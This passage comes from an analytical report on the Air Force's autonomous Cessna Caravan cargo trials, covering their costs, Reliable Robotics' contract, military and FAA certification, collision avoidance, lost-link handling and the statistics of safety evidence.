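On this basis the C-130J costs only 2.3 times as much as the Caravan, and it becomes cheaper per pound at around 2,800 pounds. In practice the limit is a little lower, because flights come in whole numbers. Two Caravan flights can deliver 2,400 pounds for less than one C-130J flight, but three cost more.

This comparison is somewhat biased against the Caravan. The 1,200-pound load is for a trip of about 1,150 miles, but the average flight at Agile Flag 24-3 was much shorter. On a short trip the Caravan needs less fuel, so it could carry a load closer to its 3,000-pound maximum, which would raise the break-even point back to about 6,900 pounds. A C-130J would also spend much of a short flight climbing and descending, below its cruising speed.

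Delivering a single pump 140 miles would cost about $1,200 by Caravan and $2,700 by C-130J. The saving is a little over half, well short of the four fifths you would expect from the hourly rates.

The Caravan figure may also leave out a lot. Clouse says the rates for the larger aircraft cover direct costs such as fuel, maintenance and crew, but he doesn't break down the Caravan's rate, which he says depends on how much the aircraft flies. It might or might not include the remote supervisor, the ground station, the communications link and upkeep of the autonomy equipment. The retrofit is probably extra.

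A more serious omission is the cost of a Caravan with a pilot. Freight airlines have flown Caravans with one pilot for decades. Most of the saving over a C-130J comes from using a small aircraft, which the Air Force could do without autonomy. Removing the pilot saves one person's pay, and perhaps not even that if every aircraft needs its own supervisor on the ground. Clouse doesn't describe anyone supervising several Caravans at once.

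The better case for autonomy is that pilots are scarce and the Air Force doesn't want to lose them. Reliable argues that an aircraft without a crew can keep flying when a pilot would have to rest, and that its supervisor can stay away from danger. Adm. Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that he would "never send a human to do something a machine can do". But the supervisor would still need a safe place to work, and Guam is within range of Chinese missiles.

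Col. Max Bremer of Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport fleet, said that commanders used to have to choose between paying for a full-size cargo aircraft and going without the delivery. When they would have gone without, the main benefit of a Caravan is getting a grounded jet back in the air a day sooner, which could be worth much more than any saving on fuel. The Air Force hasn't estimated that value in its accounts of the exercises.

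### The $17.4 million contract

Reliable stayed out of REFORPAC, partly because of its schedule for FAA certification. AFWERX had selected the company in March 2024 for the smaller of its two bridging awards. That September, Reliable Robotics (2024) said the money would pay for more flights on representative military missions, with the aircraft configured as an uncrewed system. On 26 August 2025, Reliable became the first of the two companies to announce a sale, a $17.4 million Air Force contract.

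The contract covers the purchase, integration and testing of one Reliable Autonomy System on a Cessna 208B, according to Reliable Robotics (2025). It is unclear whether the price includes the aircraft. David O'Brien, a retired major general who runs the company's government business, said that the Air Force would buy the Cessna from Reliable "separately", as quoted in AIN's *U.S. Air Force Buys Autonomous Freighter from Reliable Robotics*. But Luke (2025), in *Reliable secures $17.4M USAF deal for autonomy system*, describes the $17.4 million deal as covering a Cessna equipped with the system. If O'Brien is right, the money may cover only the system and its integration and testing.

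Either way, $17.4 million is a lot for one small cargo plane. If the aircraft flew 1,000 hours during its trial, the contract alone would add $17,400 an hour, more than the hourly operating cost of two C-130Js. Later aircraft should be far cheaper, since the first one's price includes development and testing. Even so, the calculation suggests that an hourly operating rate can leave out much of what an aircraft costs.

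Reliable didn't say which Air Force budget the money came from. Its announcement ends with descriptions of AFRL and AFWERX, and O'Brien told AIN that the company would work with AFWERX to choose the first site, so AFWERX was at least closely involved. If AFWERX also paid, the Air Force's innovation arm was buying from a company it had already funded, which would be weaker evidence of demand than an order from Air Mobility Command or Pacific Air Forces, the sort of transition partner Allvin wanted for such projects.

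The deal goes further than the exercises, in which the companies ran the flights and went home after a week or so. O'Brien told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Reliable would hand the aircraft over and that the Air Force would operate it for about a year, probably in the Pacific. The plan is to fly it with no pilot on board, according to a March 2026 release on Business Wire. A year with an Air Force unit would show whether airmen can keep the aircraft working through bad weather, broken parts and staff changes.

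O'Brien expected development work in the first half of 2026 and operations from 2026 into 2027. In April 2026, when Reliable raised $160 million, the company still said its Air Force operations would begin that year. Alcock (2026), in *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System*, expected trial cargo flights in the Indo-Pacific later that year. Reliable also reported commitments from commercial and military customers for more than 200 autonomy systems.

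Reliable's latest known flights were in Albuquerque in October 2026, for a civil federal program (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). As of early December, neither the company nor the Air Force appears to have announced that the military Caravan had been delivered or had flown in the Pacific. The schedule may have slipped, or the Air Force may not want to disclose where it is flying the aircraft.

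## Certifying and trusting aircraft that fly themselves

Before the Air Force can fly its new Caravan with nobody on board, someone has to decide it is safe enough. A military flight release lets a particular aircraft fly particular missions for the Air Force, which accepts the risk. Certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design, which civil operators can then buy and use. Xwing and Reliable Robotics both received military approval in early 2024. Reliable doesn't expect its first FAA approval until 2028, and that approval will still require a pilot in the cockpit.

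### The military flight release

Defense Department policy requires an airworthiness assessment even for aircraft the military only leases, according to MilitaryLeak's *Reliable Robotics Awarded Military Airworthiness Approval for Autonomous Flight System* (2024). A company flying cargo for the Air Force in its own Caravan therefore needs one.

Reim reports in *XWing Demos Autonomous Cessna, Reliable Robotics Gets Airworthiness* that Reliable announced its approval on 30 January 2024. To get it, the company analyzed the system's safety, evaluated its maintenance and operation, and tested the flight technology, according to Defence Blog's *US Air Force is one step closer to getting remotely piloted cargo*. The approval covers test flights and operational missions, including cargo missions. Xwing's airworthiness release let its Caravan carry Air Force cargo in unrestricted airspace, outside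 closed-off ranges like the one at Duke Field. Daleo writes in *Xwing Awarded Military Airworthiness for Autonomous Cessna Caravan* that this release was the first under Autonomy Prime.

Daleo credits AFWERX with awarding Xwing's release. AFWERX's own airworthiness and test lead, Hank Griffiths, welcomed Reliable's approval, but it is unclear who signed either document. The signer's identity matters because AFWERX was also funding both companies and wanted their demonstrations to succeed, so an engineer with no stake in the program would be a better judge of airworthiness.

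Griffiths described Reliable's Caravan as "a certified aircraft retrofitted with an autonomous flight system". The FAA had approved the basic aircraft long before, so reviewers could concentrate on what Reliable had added, which probably made the decision easier. A safety pilot would have made it easier still, but it is unclear whether either approval allowed flights without one.

The Caravan the Air Force is buying is a harder case because it is meant to fly with nobody on board. It will presumably need its own release.

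### The FAA's approval

Reliable Robotics wants a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a change to an existing design. The company and the FAA first had to agree on which rules apply, and they did so in August 2022 in a G-1 issue paper. The company said at the time that the system would keep the autopilot on from taxi to landing, "with a single pilot on board for abnormal procedures".

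The G-2 issue papers came next and set out how the company will show that it meets those rules. Goldstein describes four stages in *Reliable Robotics Makes Progress On FAA Means Of Compliance*. The company explains its proposal, the FAA adds its requirements, the two negotiate, and they sign a final agreement. The negotiation matters a lot because the current rules for small aircraft mostly set safety objectives without specifying how Reliable should prove, for example, that a computer can taxi.

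The FAA approved the overall certification plan in July 2023. It later accepted the tests and analysis that Reliable proposed for its navigation and autopilot systems, which DOM Magazine's *Reliable Robotics Continues Momentum towards Certification of Autonomous Flight System* called an industry first. That agreement covers the contiguous United States and Alaska but not the Pacific islands where the Air Force most wants to use the aircraft, so the military will have to make its own judgment there.

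Reliable and the FAA agree on what the company must prove, but the company has not proved it yet. In Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*, Reliable's chief executive, Robert Rose, said the company must fly many tests, run many more in a simulator, show that the simulator is realistic, and validate each piece of hardware separately. The FAA then has to review all the evidence, and may ask for more.

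Rose's forecasts have not held up well. In December 2022 he expected certification within two years, and in July 2023 he expected it in 18 to 24 months. In October 2026, more than three years later, he still expected it in 18 to 24 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*. The latest forecast implies approval between April and October 2028, which agrees with the 2028 target the company gave investors in April.

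The military route was much quicker. Reliable won its Phase III contract in October 2022 and received military approval 15 months later. It had sent the FAA a draft certification plan by mid-2019, so the civil route will take about nine years if the new forecast is right. Part of the difference is that the military reviewers were approving one company's aircraft for limited use and could draw on years of work Reliable had already done for the FAA.

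### Seeing traffic and keeping in touch

Moving the pilot to the ground requires a further approval, which Rose estimates is at least three years away. According to Aviation Week, that approval will cover better detect-and-avoid capability and a way to handle a lost radio link.

A pilot in the cockpit can look out of the window for other aircraft. When Reliable flew its Caravan with nobody on board in 2023, a team on the ground did part of this job, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*. This works for a 12-minute flight around one airport, but a 400-mile delivery would require a great many observers.

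Reliable Robotics plans to replace them with several sensors. One receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and another signals their transponders and picks up the replies. Radar detects aircraft that neither broadcast nor reply. Near Earth's drone tests in Florida left the problem of detecting such aircraft unsolved. Rose expects the radar to be certified by the end of 2027.

An onboard computer combines this information and runs ACAS Xu, a version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for uncrewed aircraft. The remote supervisor sees the traffic on a display. Because the computer is on board, the aircraft should in principle be able to avoid traffic even when the supervisor has lost contact with it.

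According to Reliable Robotics (2026), the supervisor is also responsible for the aircraft's safety and for carrying out air traffic controllers' instructions, and both duties depend on the link. The company plans to use two satellite networks, Iridium and Viasat, plus ground radio near airports. Viasat's satellites are about 22,000 miles up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, and a reply takes just as long. This delay is tolerable in cruise, when the software is steering. The faster ground radio is better near a busy runway, where a controller may want an immediate answer.

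Backup links make a total loss of contact less likely, but the aircraft still needs a procedure for when it happens. It should fly predictably, because controllers can no longer reroute it through the supervisor and have to move other aircraft out of its way. Continuing along the cleared route is predictable, but it is a poor choice if a storm or a closed runway lies ahead.

Reliable has a NASA contract to test lost-link procedures and flight with weak or missing GPS. The tests will also cover visual clearances, in which a controller tells a pilot to follow another aircraft or stay clear of it by sight. A remote pilot in a California office can't do that in the usual way. Reliable plans to fly the last test with no pilot on board.

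### The Albuquerque flights

In mid-October 2026, Reliable flew its Caravan at Albuquerque International Sunport, New Mexico's largest commercial airport. The airport handles both military and civil traffic, which makes it a tougher setting than Hollister. The flight was part of a Department of Transportation program for air taxis and autonomous aircraft, separate from Autonomy Prime. According to *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026), Reliable's airline plans autonomous cargo flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. Dina reports that the program allows cargo flights before certification. The FAA will use the data to write its requirements.

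In its announcement, the FAA called the aircraft remotely piloted, but Ryan notes that the agency didn't say whether a safety pilot was aboard or how long the flight lasted. That is a serious omission, because trusting the system to operate at a busy airport with no one in the cockpit to take over would be a much bigger step than testing how well it fits into the traffic there with a safety pilot aboard.

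A safety pilot was probably on board. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation with its first certificate still 18* (2026) reports that one was in the cabin while a second pilot supervised from Mountain View, more than 700 miles away. But it dates the flight to 21 October, the day after Ryan's article appeared, so either that date is wrong or this was a different flight.

### What 43.7 hours can prove

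Companies often report how far an aircraft flew without the safety pilot touching the controls. Joby's Caravan flew for 43.7 hours on its trip to Hawaii and back, including the exercise. If the pilot never intervened in that time, how often might a pilot still need to intervene?

Let r be the true number of interventions per hour. If interventions happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

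e^(−rT).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for r:

r = ln(20) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ 43.7 ≈ 0.069 per hour.

This 95% upper bound is one intervention every 15 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but 43.7 hours of flying is too little to establish that. Adding Joby's later flight across the United States, about 19 hours at the same average speed, lowers the bound only to one every 21 hours.

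The aircraft also spent much of the time cruising over the ocean, where there are few obstacles. Landing is harder. If each of the six exercise sorties ended in one landing, six landings without help would be consistent with a system that needs help on up to 39% of landings.

The FAA's target is on a different scale. The agreed figures for Reliable's system aren't public, but the FAA's long-standing guidance for small aircraft, Advisory Circular 23.1309-1E, gives a good idea of them. Under it, each kind of catastrophic failure in a single-engine turboprop of the Caravan's weight should happen less than once in 100 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure is one expected to kill people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

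A careful pilot may intervene even when a crash is unlikely, for example because the aircraft is drifting slightly off the centerline. If only one intervention in 1,000 prevented a catastrophe, Joby's record would put the upper bound on the catastrophe rate at about one per 15,000 hours. That bound is still nearly 7,000 times the target rate.

More flying won't provide the missing evidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one catastrophic failure per 100 million flight hours would take 300 million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 Caravans, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would need 300 years, and the developer couldn't change the software during that time.

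This is why approval has to rest on analysis of the design as well. Suppose that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate that engineers can actually measure. If the aircraft has two and can fly on either, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

The calculation holds only if the computers fail independently. If just 1% of failures have a shared cause that disables both, such as a bug in software they both run, the aircraft will lose both about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the target allows. Much of certification involves looking for such shared causes, which for software means checking how engineers specified, wrote and tested it.

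Analysis covers only the failures that someone thought of, and flight tests are good at finding the others. Engineers can learn a lot from a few hundred hours of flying over varied terrain, in bad weather and around other traffic, even though those hours provide little evidence about very rare failures.

### Fewer pilots on bigger aircraft

The same questions are harder for large military aircraft, which normally have at least two pilots. The best-known work on flying them with fewer comes from Merlin Labs, which makes an autonomy system called Merlin Pilot. On 10 November 2026, Merlin announced an $8.9 million order from US Special Operations Command for more work on the C-130J (Trevithick, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military*). The order moves the project from design to integration, so a self-flying C-130J is still some way off. Merlin is also developing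 autonomy for the Air Force's KC-135 tankers.

US Africa Command is paying Merlin another $500,000 to demonstrate a self-flying air ambulance in Morocco, using a Caravan and a simulated patient. Unlike Reliable's aircraft, Merlin's is meant to operate without a ground station. The software would plan the route, talk to air traffic control in ordinary language and keep following its authorized plan if it lost contact. This suits places where an enemy may jam the link, but it leaves no one to catch the software's mistakes, and even an ambulance without a crew may carry a patient who would die in a crash.

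The C-130J order and the Morocco test are separate from Autonomy Prime. Special Operations Command and Africa Command are paying for them, and Trevithick doesn't mention AFWERX in connection with either. AFWERX has a clearer link to large aircraft through Reliable, which worked with it and AFRL on a feasibility study of automating them, according to Defence Blog. The study doesn't mean that anyone has flown an automated KC-135.

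The Air Force has also experimented with very small crews on its existing tankers and transports. It has presented this as a way to fly more missions in a major war, but the idea has raised safety concerns, according to TWZ's *Work Toward KC-135 Tankers That Fly Themselves, Uncrewed Cargo Aircraft Pressing Ahead*. Software like Merlin's could make such flights safer by helping a tired pilot who would otherwise be flying alone.

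Removing the crew altogether is a more distant prospect. Autonomy for very large aircraft isn't available yet but is coming, according to the standfirst of *Air Force contemplates unmanned tankers* (Williams, 2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in February 2026 the Air Force's options for its next tanker still included an uncrewed one, and Northrop Grumman was proposing a small uncrewed refueler alongside two larger aircraft. The service hopes to field the new tanker in the mid-2030s.

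The KC-135 tankers, most of which are over 60 years old, will need pilots for a long time. In September 2026, Maj. Gen. Gerald Donohue, the deputy commander of Air Mobility Command, said that "the last KC-135 pilot has not been born" (Stassis, 2026, *Tanker fleet modernization will continue for decades, US Air Force officials say*).

Cargo aircraft may get there sooner. That same month, Textron, which owns Cessna, offered the Pentagon a version of its SkyCourier transport with no cockpit, according to *Cessna Cuts Cockpit Out Of SkyCourier Cargo Hauler For Uncrewed Logistics* (Seck, 2026). Leaving out the cockpit frees space for cargo but leaves no seat for a safety pilot, so Textron would have to gather much of its evidence on the ordinary version first.

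### How much proof is enough?

DroneXL reports that Reliable is seeking civil certification under existing regulations, without special exemptions. The case for this is strong. If engineers write down what the software should do in every situation they can identify, the FAA can check each requirement against a test. An independent regulator is also less likely than an innovation office to be swayed by a good demonstration. And Reliable could sell a certified system to airlines, so the military wouldn't have to pay for all of it.

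But this route is slow, and so far it has put off the hardest part, which is handling abnormal situations. Reliable's first certificate will leave those to a pilot on board. Software can also pass every check and still do the wrong thing if the people who wrote the requirements overlooked something.

The Air Force has reasons to move faster. Its secretary, Troy Meink, wants 1,000 new autonomous aircraft of various kinds by 2032, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*. Gen. Mike Minihan, who ran Air Mobility Command before he retired, calls autonomous aircraft "a true force multiplier" because they can supply more places without risking crews. Neither argument establishes how much extra risk is acceptable, but a commander might accept some if the alternative is sending a crew within range of enemy missiles. In that situation, crews could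 die while the Air Force waits for an uncrewed aircraft with a one-in-100-million failure rate.

That argument is much stronger for flights over the Pacific than for flights over Sacramento. If an uncrewed Caravan crashes into the ocean, the Air Force loses an aircraft and some spare parts, but a crash into an airliner or a neighborhood can kill people who never agreed to the risk. A sensible compromise would be to allow uncrewed flights first over water and on routes with little traffic, and to require something close to the civil standard before the aircraft fly over cities. The Air Force can do this through a military release, which applies to particular missions.

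Pilots' unions object most strongly to removing the second pilot from large aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, argues that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and share the work in an emergency. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has studied a mild form of reduced-crew flight, in which one airline pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. In the study, published in 2025, the agency could not show that this would be as safe as keeping both at the controls. The pilot flying alone may fall ill or make an error that nobody notices, and the resting pilot isn't much help for the first few minutes after waking.

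These objections don't apply to the Caravan in the same way, because freight airlines already fly it with one pilot. Reliable's first product would give that pilot an autopilot that stays on throughout the flight. This could plausibly prevent many accidents caused by loss of control or by flying a working aircraft into the ground, the leading causes of fatal accidents in small aircraft. The objections are stronger for the C-130J and KC-135, where software would replace a second person who can notice a strange smell, question a bad decision or deal with a failure the manual doesn't cover.
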